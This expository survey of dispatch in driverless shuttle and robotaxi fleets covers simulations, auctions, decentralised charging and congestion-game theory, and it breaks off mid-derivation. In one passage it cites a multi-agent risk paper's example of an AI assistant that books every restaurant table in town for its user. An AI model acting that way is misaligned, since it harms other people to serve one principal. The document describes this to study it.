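# Decentralised dispatch of autonomous shuttles as a test of coordination failures among AI agents

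## Background: driverless fleets, dispatch and shared capacity

A shared autonomous vehicle is a driverless car or shuttle that serves many passengers. Most of those on city streets are robotaxis, which carry one party at a time, while shuttles carry several together. In *Enhanced Mobility with Connectivity and Automation*, Zhao and Malikopoulos (2019) treat these vehicles as a development of carsharing, the short-term rental of cars from a common stock, with the large practical difference that a driverless car can drive itself to where the next customer is likely to be. No large fleet existed when they wrote. By September 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, ran over 4,000 vehicles in 14 US cities and gave more than 500,000 rides a week (MATR, *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities*, 2026). Amazon's Zoox is much smaller and had carried nearly a million riders in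 total when it began charging fares in Las Vegas in August 2026 (Axios, *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas*, 2026).

The word "shared" can be confusing because some authors use it for a fleet that many people use but never at the same time. Li, Alharbi and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Reproducibility in the Control of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* and recommend "ridepooling" for strangers riding together. Pooling makes a fleet much harder to run because the possible combinations of passengers multiply once a vehicle has four or more seats to fill, so researchers often resort to rules of thumb such as first come, first served.

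### The four decisions of dispatch

Dispatch means deciding which vehicle serves which request, which route it takes, and where idle vehicles go. In an electric fleet, it also means deciding when each vehicle charges.

Matching means pairing vehicles with requests. In the simplest version, each vehicle takes at most one passenger and each passenger gets at most one vehicle. Each possible pair has a score, such as the distance the car must drive to the pickup, and the dispatcher looks for the set of pairs with the lowest total. Pairing the closest car and passenger first often gives a higher total. For example, on a straight road, passenger P is at kilometre 0, car A at kilometre 3, passenger Q at kilometre 5 and car B at kilometre 9. Car A is closest to Q, but if it goes there, B has to drive 9 km to reach P, and the two cars drive 11 km in total. Sending A to P and B to Q takes 7 km. Zhao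 and Malikopoulos describe a comparison by Hanna and colleagues in which methods that considered all pairs together reduced empty driving, waiting times and the variation in waiting times across a fleet, compared with methods that gave passengers the nearest car.

Routing a vehicle means choosing the order of its stops and the path it takes through the streets between them. Li and colleagues see large potential in choosing paths for the fleet as a whole instead of sending each car down its shortest path, since a dispatcher can spread cars over several roads or stagger them in time to keep a bottleneck clear.

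More trips end in some places than begin there, so cars pile up in those places and run short elsewhere. Repositioning, or "rebalancing", moves idle vehicles to where the dispatcher expects demand. A standard formulation maximises the profit from passenger trips minus the cost of empty ones, with the number of cars at each station equal to the number in the previous period, plus arrivals, minus departures. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* found that Waymo's cars in California had a passenger on board for 36% of their mileage in the first month of commercial service, and that this share levelled off at 55–57% from mid-2025. The remaining miles went on driving to pickups, repositioning and waiting for work. In a simulation by Winter and colleagues that Zhao and Malikopoulos review, leaving idle cars where they were gave passengers the shortest waits of five strategies but did worst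 on street occupancy and parking turnover.

Charging constrains dispatch. A car with a low battery may have to turn down a request and drive to a charger, where it may find other cars. Waymo has told its California regulator that its fleet is fully electric, so all its cars face this constraint. The same review includes a model of an electric fleet in Manhattan by Bauer and colleagues, who concluded that building enough chargers may be a bigger obstacle than battery range.

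### Who decides

Much of the research on these fleets assumes a single dispatcher with access to every request and every vehicle's position. Zhao and Malikopoulos note that an operator with control over the whole network may reach the best solution for the system as a whole. But the computation is difficult, because the number of decisions grows with the fleet when software plans for each vehicle individually. Li and colleagues warn that dividing up the problem keeps it manageable but may lower the quality of the decisions. A central dispatcher also optimises for whatever objective its owner sets, often profit, so its solution is best only by that measure.

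In a second arrangement, several companies use the same streets, each with its own central dispatcher. Dispatch within each fleet works as before, but nobody assigns cars across fleets, so two companies may both send empty cars to the same theatre at closing time.

In a fully decentralised fleet, each vehicle makes its own decisions based on its position, its battery level and whatever information reaches it. One way to build such a fleet is multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents at once by trial and reward. Li and colleagues explain that this scales better than a single controller because no one program has to handle the whole city, but that training is more complex because it must account for how the vehicles affect one another. Jager and colleagues simulated a mixed design with a central dispatcher, in which the vehicles still competed for customers and chose their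 own routes and charging.

According to operators' own accounts, the robotaxis of 2026 are dispatched company by company. Waymo first gave this job to people. Its *Getting ready for more early riders in Phoenix* (2018) introduced a "fleet dispatch" team to keep the right number of vehicles on the road. Software now does the matching. Waymo's job notice *Software Engineer, Marketplace Optimization* (2025) describes systems that manage trip requests, match vehicles to riders, calculate prices and position vehicles for future demand. Another Waymo notice lists pricing, matching and positioning as the company's three primary decision-making systems. Waymo also works out routes on Google's servers, according to its *Staff Software Engineer, Route Optimization*, and the team behind its *Software Engineer, Fleet Orchestration & Optimization* builds systems that pool information about the fleet to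 coordinate it automatically. The notices reveal little about the algorithms, but they show that the company decides for the fleet as a whole.

Each vehicle's onboard system does the driving. Waymo's remote assistants give the cars advice in unusual situations, and there are too few of them to direct traffic. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026.

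Other operators divide the work between companies differently. In China, Pony.ai supplies the driving software for a joint fleet, while its partner Chenqi Mobility owns and dispatches the cars (AAP, *Pony.ai and Chenqi Mobility Launch Joint Robotaxi Fleet*). Riders in Austin hail Waymo's 300 local cars through the Uber app (Axios, *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like*, 2026). Zoox keeps its charging, maintenance and fleet management tools in-house, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association. This is consistent with central dispatch but doesn't establish how Zoox matches riders to cars.

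Full decentralisation, with each vehicle picking its own passengers, has existed only in simulations, including one of shuttles in Trento, Italy. In cities, control of robotaxis is decentralised only between companies, though this is becoming more common. Waymo and Zoox both carry riders in San Francisco, as TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026) reported in September. In December, TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026) described another contest in Las Vegas involving the same two companies. Human drivers, who each make their own decisions, share the roads with these fleets.

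### Agents and the capacity they share

An agent is anything that observes, chooses and acts towards an objective. A commuter who checks the traffic and picks a road is an agent, and so is a shuttle that chooses its own passengers. A company's dispatcher counts as a single agent however many cars it moves. An AI agent is a language model (a program that reads and produces text) acting through tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

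Capacity is how much use a road, charger, server or tool can handle in a given time. A supermarket till, for example, might have a capacity of thirty customers an hour. As demand nears or exceeds capacity, the queue lengthens. Congestion is the resulting loss of speed or service for everyone in the queue.

An externality is an effect, good or bad, that an agent's choice has on others and that the agent's own objective leaves out. For example, a driver who double-parks to fetch a coffee saves a minute's walk but holds up every car behind.

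A user equilibrium is a state in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. For example, shoppers who always join the shortest queue soon even the queues out, and then nobody gains by switching. The system optimum is the allocation with the lowest total cost over all agents, and it can be quite different from the equilibrium. After a football match, stewards may cut the crowd's total waiting time by sending some people to a farther gate, even though any one of them would get out sooner by going back to the near one. Without the stewards, too many people use the near gate because each ignores the delay to those behind. Theorists measure the gap with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the total cost at the optimum.

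A common-pool resource is open to many users, and one user's take leaves less for the rest. Kerbside parking is an example, and robotaxis already use it. A Houston resident complained that a Waymo car had sat on her street for five days, in a city that limits such parking to 24 hours. According to SlashGear's *Idling Waymo Robotaxis Catch The Attention Of Houston Police*, Waymo replied that its cars use public parking spaces between trips to avoid congesting the streets. That explanation is reasonable, but the practice eases demand for road space by taking up parking that others could use.

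### Miscoordination and conflict

Agents that share capacity can fail each other for different reasons. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures into three kinds according to the agents' objectives. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same objective but fail to act together. Conflict occurs when their objectives differ and they reach an outcome even though another would have made at least one of them better off and none worse off. Examples include wars, lawsuits and the depletion of a fishery. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where they ought to compete, as when sellers jointly raise prices.

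Two agents have identical objectives if they win or lose together, as members of a team do. If they compete for a prize that only one can win, their objectives are symmetric but not identical. Two shuttles with exactly the same software may therefore still be rivals. This happens if the developer rewards each shuttle for the passengers it carries itself, because each then gains from reaching a passenger before the other does. Rewarding both for shortening the waits of all passengers makes them a team.

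Agents that share a goal can also fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI language model, on US driving conventions, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The copies' objectives did not conflict, and either convention would have worked if both had followed it. The researchers created the mismatch deliberately, so the experiment shows how such a failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often it would happen on a real street.

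Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination will tend to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. But conflict may get worse, because a more capable agent can pursue a selfish objective more effectively. They give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later.

This scheme has no categories for congestion, free-riding or herding, so placing them in it takes some inference. Congestion can be either miscoordination or conflict. It is miscoordination when cars from one fleet, all serving the same objective, crowd into a street that a better plan would have kept clear. It can be conflict when the cars belong to rival companies and each company ignores the other's delays. Strictly, it is conflict only if some other arrangement would help somebody without hurting anybody. Moving to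 the system optimum does not guarantee that, because it lowers the total delay but may lengthen some trips, so the losers might need compensation. Some congestion is not a coordination failure, because even a perfect dispatcher will keep some people waiting if more want to cross a bridge than it can carry.

An agent free-rides when it benefits from a shared resource, or from others' restraint, without doing its share. Free-riding is a form of conflict because it requires an agent whose interests differ from the group's. A shuttle that treats every passenger's wait as its own loss gains nothing by leaving unprofitable trips to others.

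Herding occurs when many agents make the same choice at once because they share information or a way of deciding. It is harder to classify because the term describes how a failure arises, not what the agents are trying to achieve. Hammond and colleagues list something close to it, "homogeneity and correlated failures", among their risk factors. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models in simulated markets, describes these risk factors as cutting across the failure modes. For example, every idle car might receive the same forecast of a crowd outside a concert hall and drive there. This is miscoordination if the cars belong to one fleet, but it may be conflict if they belong to rival companies that buy the same forecast, because each company would prefer the others to stay away.

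None of these definitions is specific to vehicles. AI agents also compete for limited capacity, in their case computing power, servers and tools, and have objectives set by others. However, no established research programme uses shuttle fleets as a model of AI agents, and the evidence on each comes from separate fields, so any inference from one to the other needs its own support. Some failures in a fleet may occur because vehicles take up space, cannot be copied and need several minutes to undo a wrong turn. The comparison therefore requires separating these failures from those that depend only on many agents sharing limited capacity.

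## How shuttles share out passengers without a dispatcher

A shuttle with no dispatcher has to find its own passengers and decide how far to detour for them. In *Agent-based Framework for Self-Organization of Collective and Autonomous Shuttle Fleets*, Bucchiarone, De Sanctis and Bencomo (2021) simulated a fleet of such shuttles on the street map of Trento to help city planners estimate how many shuttles a service would need. Their shuttles do not communicate with one another, so the results show what purely local rules can achieve. Other researchers have let vehicles exchange messages or given them a common plan in advance, and have compared the results with central dispatch.

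### What a Trento shuttle does

The simulated city has commuters, twelve-seat shuttles and ordinary cars that drive around to create traffic. Traffic slows as the streets fill up. Each commuter has a home, a workplace and a starting time between 8 and 10 a.m. Before work, the commuter looks for a lift, waits a set time for a shuttle to come near, and travels alone if none does.

An empty shuttle wanders until it meets a person or group looking for a lift. It takes the farthest of their destinations as its final target, plans a route there and offers them a price. A distant target makes the route longer, so the shuttle is more likely to meet more passengers on the way.

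From then on, the shuttle checks everyone it finds along the road against the trip it has already begun. A new passenger's destination must lie within 20 degrees, as seen from the shuttle, of the destinations of those on board. For a place 5 km ahead, this allows a sideways distance of about 1.8 km. Bucchiarone and colleagues chose 20 degrees after trial runs in which wider angles steadily worsened the results. The shuttle also turns down anyone going to a stop it has already visited, because driving back would lengthen the route for everybody else, and it takes no more people than it has free seats.

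A passenger who passes these tests and is going to a stop already on the route gets on. If the destination is new, the shuttle works down its list of stops, starting from its current position, and inserts the destination at the first point from which it is closer than the next planned stop. Suppose the shuttle has stops 2 km and 6 km ahead on a straight road, and a new passenger wants to get off at 4 km. The 2 km stop is closer to the shuttle than the new destination, so it stays first. From that stop, the new destination is 2 km away and the 6 km stop is 4 km away, so the new destination goes between them. If the next planned stop is closer every time, the new destination goes at the end of the list.

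The shuttle makes one more check before it inserts a stop ahead of others. If its first passenger is on the way to work, the trip with the extra stop must take less than 1.5 times as long as the original trip and still fit into the time available. The shuttle also updates the other passengers' arrival times to keep them from running too late, but the 1.5 limit applies only to the first passenger.

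These calculations are small, since the work grows with the number of waiting passengers times the number of stops, and a twelve-seat shuttle never has more than eleven stops to compare. But because each shuttle decides locally, it takes no account of the others. Two shuttles may drive along the same street while the next street has none. A commuter may also board the first shuttle to arrive when another, already going to the same place, is a minute behind.

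### How many commuters got a lift

In the first set of runs, the researchers used 30 shuttles for 400 commuters and varied how widely the workplaces were spread. The shuttles carried 355 commuters when each had a different workplace, 331 when there were two workplaces, and 316 when there was one. The average wait rose from 2.61 minutes to 5.44 and then 7.18.

A common destination made sharing easier in some respects. The average distance per shuttle fell from 29.4 km to 15.3 km, and the average fare from €2.60 to €1.45. Waits were longer, probably because a full shuttle stays full until the end when everyone is going to the same place, whereas scattered destinations free up seats along the way. Each shuttle gave 12 lifts on average with scattered workplaces and 11 with shared ones, which fits this explanation, but Bucchiarone and colleagues did not test it.

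The researchers then tested a larger fleet of 50 shuttles with 250 to 1,000 commuters. As demand grew, the share of commuters who got a lift fell from 95.2% to 82.6%, the average wait rose from 1.23 to 3.31 minutes, and the number of lifts per shuttle rose from 5 to 17. At 1,000 commuters, 33 of those served were late for work, by 6.7 minutes on average. The researchers consider 750 to 1,000 commuters a good match for a fleet of this size, because with fewer customers the shuttles run partly empty and each rider pays a larger share of the cost.

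Finally, the researchers kept demand at 1,000 commuters and varied the fleet size. Forty shuttles served 73.9% of the commuters, 50 served 82.6%, 60 served 91.1% and 70 served 92%. Each of the first two increases served more than 80 extra commuters, but the last served only nine. With 70 shuttles, 80 commuters still travelled alone, and a dispatcher with access to every request might have sent an idle shuttle to some of them. How many is unknown, because the study included no run with a central dispatcher handling the same trips.

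The evidence is also limited to one city, and Bucchiarone and colleagues acknowledge that a different street layout, price or angle could change the numbers. Every shuttle follows the same rules for the same service, so none has an objective that conflicts with another's, and duplicated work is miscoordination at most. The simulation shows how well local rules perform, but not what happens when vehicles compete. Nor do the shuttles help one another, for example by picking up the passengers of a nearby shuttle that has broken down. The researchers leave that to future work.

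### The fare rule and the delay it leaves out

The Trento shuttles split the cost of a trip one leg at a time, a leg being the stretch between two stops. Each person on board pays

fare for the leg = (length in km × price per km) ÷ number of passengers on board.

A rider's total fare is the sum of the charges for each leg they rode. In all three experiments the price was €1 per km. Most riders paid about €2 for a trip, but there were peaks of roughly €12 and €20, which Bucchiarone and colleagues attribute to long distances and to shuttles with few people to share the cost.

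The rule counts kilometres and ignores time, although it seems fair because nobody pays for a stretch they didn't ride. Suppose two riders have 4 km left to go, which costs €4, so each owes €2. A third rider now boards, and the route grows to 6 km to include the new destination. If all three stay aboard almost to the end, they split €6 and each pays about €2. The first two riders pay about the same as before but travel 2 km farther, which takes each of them four more minutes at 30 km/h. The newcomer's marginal cost, the total delay added to everyone else, is therefore eight minutes, and nobody is charged for it.

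If the third rider's destination had been on the way, each fare would have dropped to about €1.33, but the detour uses up the whole saving. The check on the first passenger would not have prevented the detour if that passenger's original trip was longer than 4 km and left enough time before work. At a constant speed, an extra 2 km lengthens such a trip by less than half.

Under this fare rule, the fares for a leg add up to the cost of that leg however many passengers share it, so an extra passenger brings in money only by making the route longer. In the runs with shared workplaces, the fleet took in €497 and €458, almost exactly one euro for each of the 498 and 458 kilometres that the 30 shuttles drove. If a developer trained each shuttle to earn as much as possible, the training would reward detours but not filling a seat on the existing route. The Trento shuttles follow fixed rules and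 do not try to maximise their takings, so this problem did not arise in the simulation.

### Auctions and exchanged requests

Shuttles that exchange messages can avoid going after the same passenger. But Lujak, Giordani and colleagues (2020) point out in *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* that the information vehicles in a decentralised fleet receive from each other may be out of date, and many vehicles may then act on the same outdated information. They add that nobody can predict with certainty how such a fleet will behave as a whole.

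Shuttles can use messages to hold an auction for each passenger. *AV-OLRA* (Daoud, Balbo and colleagues, 2023) tested this with simulated driverless taxis that carry one party at a time. The taxis communicate by radio with a range of 250 metres and relay messages for one another. Taxis that can reach one another, directly or through relays, form a "connected set". When a request appears, taxis in the set can bid for it. They determine the winner among themselves, without an auctioneer, and the winner adds the request to its schedule.

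The taxis can also trade requests after an auction. For example, one taxi may be due to reach a passenger in ten minutes when another drops someone off around the corner from that passenger. The taxis then bid again to determine whether handing over the request would improve the result for the connected set. *ORNInA*, an earlier paper by the same team, introduced this exchange as the "pull-demand" protocol. It addresses a weakness that Lujak and colleagues note in conventional ride-hailing, which does not reassign a driver after a match even if a better match exists. In its simplest form, the protocol moves one request at a time, so it can miss improvements that require moving several at once.

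Daoud and colleagues compared the auctions with four other methods. In the simplest, each taxi heads for the nearest request without consulting the others, and the first to arrive gets the passenger. In another, one taxi in each connected set acts as dispatcher and calculates the best allocation for the set. The other two are forms of distributed constraint optimisation, in which taxis repeatedly send their neighbours provisional choices and revise them. They tested all five methods on a small street network in Saint-Étienne with up to 20 taxis, and on a reduced set of real trip records from Manhattan with up to 600.

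The methods differ greatly in how much communication they need. Daoud, Balbo and colleagues (2021), in *A Generic Multi-Agent Model for Resource Allocation Strategies in Online On-Demand Transport*, counted messages in a fleet of ten taxis. Auctions used 53 messages per taxi and 37.7 megabytes of data, compared with 21 messages and 11.2 megabytes for the dispatcher. The constraint methods used more than 5,000 messages per taxi. Auctions also changed the taxis' schedules least often, half as often as the dispatcher did and about an eighth as often as the constraint methods did.

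The dispatcher earned the most profit. The auctions beat one of the two constraint methods on both profit and the share of requests served, but whether they beat the other depended on fleet size. The taxis that ignored each other needed a larger fleet to give the same service, because two could set off for the same passenger and learn only late that one trip was wasted. Daoud and colleagues show the gap between the auctions and the dispatcher in graphs but give no number. In *Multi-agent Approach to Resource Allocation in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Daoud describes the auctions' quality as "very good" compared with central solvers, also without a figure.

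This comparison favours the decentralised methods because the dispatcher has only the information available within its connected set. With a radio range of 250 metres, two taxis 5 km apart need a chain of at least 19 others between them to communicate. If the chain breaks, the fleet splits into groups that plan separately. Suppose one group has two idle taxis and one request, while another, just out of range, has one taxi and two requests. Even if each group makes the best possible plan for its own members, a passenger waits while a taxi stands idle nearby. Daoud and colleagues state formally that the best solution for the whole fleet is not the union of the best solutions for its connected sets. Central dispatch within each set doesn't help, since a short range leaves several dispatchers that cannot communicate with one another.

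Groups change as taxis drive in and out of range. In busier fleets, more information spreads between taxis, and the auctions and both constraint methods perform almost equally well. Daoud suggests restricting the taxis' movements to keep them in contact, or to keep at least one taxi within range of any place where requests appear. Either would use some of the fleet's driving time to maintain communication.

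The simulations include taxis that are out of range of each other, but they assume that any two taxis in range can communicate, so they don't cover messages lost within range. A lost message would probably cause a different problem from being out of range. If a winning bid didn't reach one of the bidders, two taxis could schedule the same passenger, which the auction is meant to prevent.

### Cruising without any contact

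Losing all contact is simpler in one way, since no vehicle can be misled by a message that others have not received. *Decentralised cooperative cruising of autonomous ride-sourcing fleets* (Chen, Valadkhani and Ramezani, 2021) presents an emergency plan for a driverless taxi fleet that has lost all communication. A central dispatcher normally runs the fleet, but during the failure the taxis cannot reach the dispatcher, the passengers or each other. They have to find people at the roadside, and can detect them only within 20 seconds' drive, about 50 to 60 metres on most roads.

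Each taxi carries the same program, the same records of past trips and the last known positions of waiting passengers, and exchanges no information with the others during the failure. The program scores every road with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages. A road scores highly if many trips start there and those trips end where the taxi is likely to find its next passenger. The program then groups roads with similar scores into regions, 39 of them in Manhattan.

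Every five minutes, the program estimates how many passengers are waiting in each region and how many empty taxis should be there. It predicts pick-ups with the formula

M = α × R^0.354 × V^0.148,

where M is the expected number of pick-ups in a region, R the number of waiting passengers, V the number of empty taxis, and α a constant for that region. The small exponent on V means that extra taxis soon add very little. Doubling the number of empty taxis in a region raises expected pick-ups by only about 11%. The program therefore looks for the spread of taxis across all regions that gives the largest total.

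To reach that spread without messages, the taxis move at random with calculated probabilities. For example, if a region has 100 empty taxis and should have 70, each might leave with a probability of 30%. About 30 will go, although no taxi has information on what the others are doing. Because every program works with the same data and the same aim, the separate random choices produce roughly the intended spread. Chen and colleagues warn that some earlier methods, in which taxis choose destinations by rank or weighted chance, can send too many empty taxis to one place.

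The test of the plan used taxi records from Manhattan for five weekday mornings in June 2016. After an hour of central dispatch, communication failed from 8 to 10 a.m. Passengers gave up after waiting ten minutes. The table compares the plan with taxis that drive to random places by the fastest route, and with central dispatch that never loses contact.

| Taxis in fleet | Requests unserved, random cruising | Requests unserved, cooperative cruising | Requests unserved, central dispatch | Pick-ups by cooperative cruising, as a share of central dispatch |
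|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 53.4% | 46.0% | 38.8% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 45.2% | 35.8% | 23.4% | 80% |
| 5,000 | 38.8% | 29.4% | 10.2% | 75% |
| 6,000 | 34.4% | 25.4% | 2.0% | 74% |
| 7,000 | 31.2% | 22.4% | 0.6% | 76% |

The plan always beats random cruising, but it falls well short of central dispatch, and the gap is larger in big fleets. With 3,000 taxis, even a dispatcher has too few to serve everyone. With 7,000, the dispatcher can serve nearly everyone, while the cruising taxis still miss more than a fifth of the passengers because they don't know where people are and don't pass within 60 metres of them in time.

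With 3,000 taxis, the average wait was similar under both systems, at 362 seconds under the emergency plan and 371 under central dispatch, counting each abandoned request as 600 seconds. The cruising taxis favour busy roads, where they pick people up very quickly, but according to Chen and colleagues this comes at the expense of less popular areas. An operator who looked only at the average wait would miss that some districts had lost much of their service.

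The estimates also get worse as the failure goes on. In each period, the program subtracts the expected pick-ups from the number of people waiting, whether or not those pick-ups took place, and it receives no new information to correct the error. The test lasted two hours, left out changes in congestion and covered only a complete failure. Chen and colleagues leave partial failures to future research, although these may be harder to handle, since taxis that receive different information would no longer calculate the same plan.

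The gap in the table reflects the loss of nearly all current information as well as the loss of a dispatcher. The central dispatcher has live positions for every taxi and passenger, and the cruising taxis have neither. In the Saint-Étienne and Manhattan simulations by Daoud and colleagues, where the taxis and the dispatcher had similar information, the choice of method made much less difference. The two studies suggest that a fleet with a common objective loses more from missing information than from lacking a central decision-maker, but this is an inference across different simulations that neither study tested directly.

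### Repeated agreement between neighbours

Vehicles in contact with at least a few neighbours can try to reach an agreement that covers the whole fleet. *Resilient and Efficient Allocation for Large-Scale Autonomous Fleets via Decentralized Coordination* (Perukari and Khoroshevskaya, 2025) presents one such method, called DESIRA. It shares out charging capacity rather than passengers, but the problem is similar because many vehicles compete for something that only a limited number can have.

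Each vehicle first uses the length of its route, the traffic and the temperature to estimate how much energy it will need. It then adds a safety margin that depends on how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose the estimate is 30 kWh, with a standard deviation of 4 kWh, and the accepted risk of running short is 5%. The vehicle needs 30 + 1.645 × 4, or about 36.6 kWh. If its battery holds 25 kWh, it has to get about 11.6 kWh from chargers.

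The vehicles then settle which of them charges where using consensus-ADMM (alternating direction method of multipliers), which splits a large optimisation problem into small ones and reconciles the answers in rounds. In each round, a vehicle proposes how much to draw from each charging station, based on the previous round's figures. It sends its neighbours one number per station, which combines its proposal with a running correction. Each vehicle averages the numbers it receives and reduces the result to what the stations can supply. If its proposal was higher than the agreed figure, its correction grows and lowers its next proposal. After 10 to 20 rounds, the proposals and the agreed figures normally match.

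Perukari and Khoroshevskaya simulated fleets of 200 to 2,000 electric vehicles on the road networks of Austin and Chicago. Their decentralised method cost 5% more than a central solution with full information. It left 0.70% of vehicles short of energy (about 14 in a fleet of 2,000), compared with 0.30% (about 6) under the central solution and 2.00% (about 40) when vehicles took what was left in random order. With 2,000 vehicles, each round of calculation took 3.4 seconds with the decentralised method and 34 seconds with the central one.

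The paper includes a test of how much the messages contribute. With no communication, 1.6% of vehicles ran short. The rate fell to 1.2% when each vehicle could reach neighbours one link away, and to 0.8% with a reach of three links. Better forecasts helped about as much. Without messages, vehicles that ignored their own route and traffic data ran short 2.5% of the time, so using those data cut the rate by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for communication across three links.

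The method's failure rate was 0.70% in the main comparison but 3.2% with perfect forecasts in a separate test of forecast errors, and the paper does not explain the difference. The direction of the results is plausible and fits the other studies, but the exact size of the gap between this method and central control is uncertain.

Agreement across the fleet also requires a chain of neighbours linking every pair of vehicles. If the fleet splits into two groups that cannot communicate, each can reach only its own agreement. Each group might then send eight vehicles to a station with room for ten, staying within the limit by its own count, and sixteen would arrive. Perukari and Khoroshevskaya argue that a broken link or vehicle affects only its surroundings and that an interrupted calculation still leaves a usable allocation. Their road simulations vary how far messages reach but do not test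 links failing partway through. The closest evidence comes from a simulated group of 60 satellites with intermittent links, where the method produced 42% fewer power shortages than a greedy rule and cost at most 12% more than a central solution.

Agreeing on how to share out passengers is harder than agreeing on how to share out energy, because vehicles can split energy into any amounts but passengers come in whole numbers. In *Balancing Passenger Transport and Power Distribution*, Robbennolt, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the same mathematical technique to electric taxis that carry passengers and also deliver power to parts of a city during a blackout. They state that the technique is not guaranteed to reach an agreement when a vehicle must either take a trip or leave it.

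Two taxis at the same place with similar batteries will solve the same problem and get the same answer. If both choose the same passenger, the next round of the calculation pushes both away, and the round after that may bring both back. This can continue without ever producing a workable plan. Robbennolt and colleagues give each taxi a different, randomly chosen reluctance to change its current plan, so that one switches before the other and the deadlock ends. The cruising taxis in Manhattan rely on chance for a similar reason, since vehicles with the same program and data need some way to make different choices.

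With ten taxis on a five-junction network, the method kept passenger queues close to those under central optimisation over three simulated hours, and sometimes delivered slightly less power. On a larger network with 150 taxis, it found near-optimal plans in one to five minutes, while a central solver took between ten minutes and several hours or found no plan. The method had the most difficulty when queues were short, because many taxis then tried to serve the same few passengers.

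However, this design still has a central controller. The taxis plan their own trips in parallel and can keep their routes and battery levels private, but they report their choices to the controller in every round, and it sends back the corrections. If the controller or its connection fails, the rounds stop, and the taxis have no messages from neighbours to fall back on.

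## Congestion when each vehicle chooses its own route

The fleets described so far had a common aim, and they lost passengers mainly because they lacked information. Vehicles with perfect information can still slow one another down if each considers only its own travel time. Theorists study this problem with congestion games, which Rosenthal introduced in 1973. In a congestion game, each player chooses among shared resources, and the result of using one, such as the travel time on a road, depends only on how many players use it.

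In the basic version, each car is too small a part of the traffic to make a noticeable difference. A user equilibrium is then a state in which all the routes in use between two places take equally long and no unused route is faster. Such an equilibrium always exists, and if there are several, they all have the same total travel time.

### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest example in 1920, and *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) works through it. Two roads lead from A to B. The ring road is long but never congested, so it always takes one hour. The town road is shorter but gets congested. If a share x of the drivers use it, it takes x hours, so it takes 30 minutes with half the traffic and an hour with all of it.

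A driver has no reason to choose the ring road, because the town road never takes more than an hour and takes less if anyone stays off it. All the drivers therefore take the town road, which then takes an hour.

To find the system optimum, add up the time spent on both roads:

C(x) = x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x².

The average travel time is lowest where its slope, 2x − 1, is zero, which means half the drivers take each road. The average trip then takes 3/4 of an hour, so the price of anarchy is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3.

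Nobody loses from the even split, because drivers on the ring road still need an hour and those on the town road need only 30 minutes. The congestion in Pigou's example is therefore a conflict even in the strict sense that Hammond and colleagues use. But the even split does not last if drivers choose for themselves, because anyone on the ring road can save half an hour by switching.

The inefficiency arises because drivers ignore the delay they cause others. When a share x of the traffic is on the town road, one more driver spends x hours there and adds a total of x hours to everyone else's trips. At the even split, each of these is half an hour, and together they equal the hour that the ring road takes. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, state the general rule that, under mild conditions, the system optimum is the equilibrium drivers would reach if they counted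 the delay to others as their own. In this example, drivers would split evenly if the town road had a toll that they valued at half an hour.

### How large the loss can be

Roughgarden and Tardos studied networks with linear delays, where each road takes ax + b hours when x vehicles use it and neither a nor b is negative. They proved that total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum possible, however many roads, starting points and destinations the network has. Pigou's two-road example already reaches this ratio, so the worst-case proportional loss does not grow with the size of the network.

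The bound depends on how steeply delays rise with traffic. Transport planners often use formulas in which delay grows with the fourth power of traffic, and Roughgarden gives a bound of about 2.15 for these. There is no bound for a queue with a fixed average service rate, a standard model in computer networking, because the delay grows towards infinity as demand approaches capacity. Near capacity, a few too many users add far more delay than they would on Pigou's town road.

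The limit for linear delays rises from 4/3 to 5/2 if each player controls a noticeable share of the traffic and has to send that whole share down a single route. *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games* (2015) shows that the limit falls back to 4/3 as the players become more numerous and each controls a smaller share.

Extra road capacity can also make trips longer, as the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968. Suppose two routes lead from A to B. The northern route starts with a narrow street, which takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, and continues on a motorway that always takes an hour. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 hours.

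The city now builds a very fast link from the end of the northern narrow street to the start of the southern one. A driver can use both narrow streets and avoid the motorways. Since a narrow street never takes more than an hour, this route is never slower than either old one, and everyone takes it. Both streets fill up, and each trip takes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 hours. Going back to an old route doesn't help, because it now takes two hours as well.

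A dispatcher controlling all the vehicles would leave the link empty and keep every trip at 1.5 hours. The price of anarchy is again 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a mechanical version in which a weight hangs from springs and strings, and cutting one taut string makes the weight rise. The equations are the same, with force in place of traffic and length in place of delay, so the paradox is not specific to cars.

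### From single drivers to fleets

Each robotaxi company controls many vehicles, whereas the basic model assumes that each player controls a negligible share of the traffic. *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks* (Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses, 2009) develops the theory for companies that can divide their traffic among several routes. For Pigou's roads, the theory gives a simple formula.

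Suppose that n equal fleets carry all the traffic and each minimises the total travel time of its own vehicles. The vehicles go where their company sends them. Let X be the share of all traffic on the town road and y the part of it that belongs to one fleet. That fleet's total travel time is

yX + (1/n − y).

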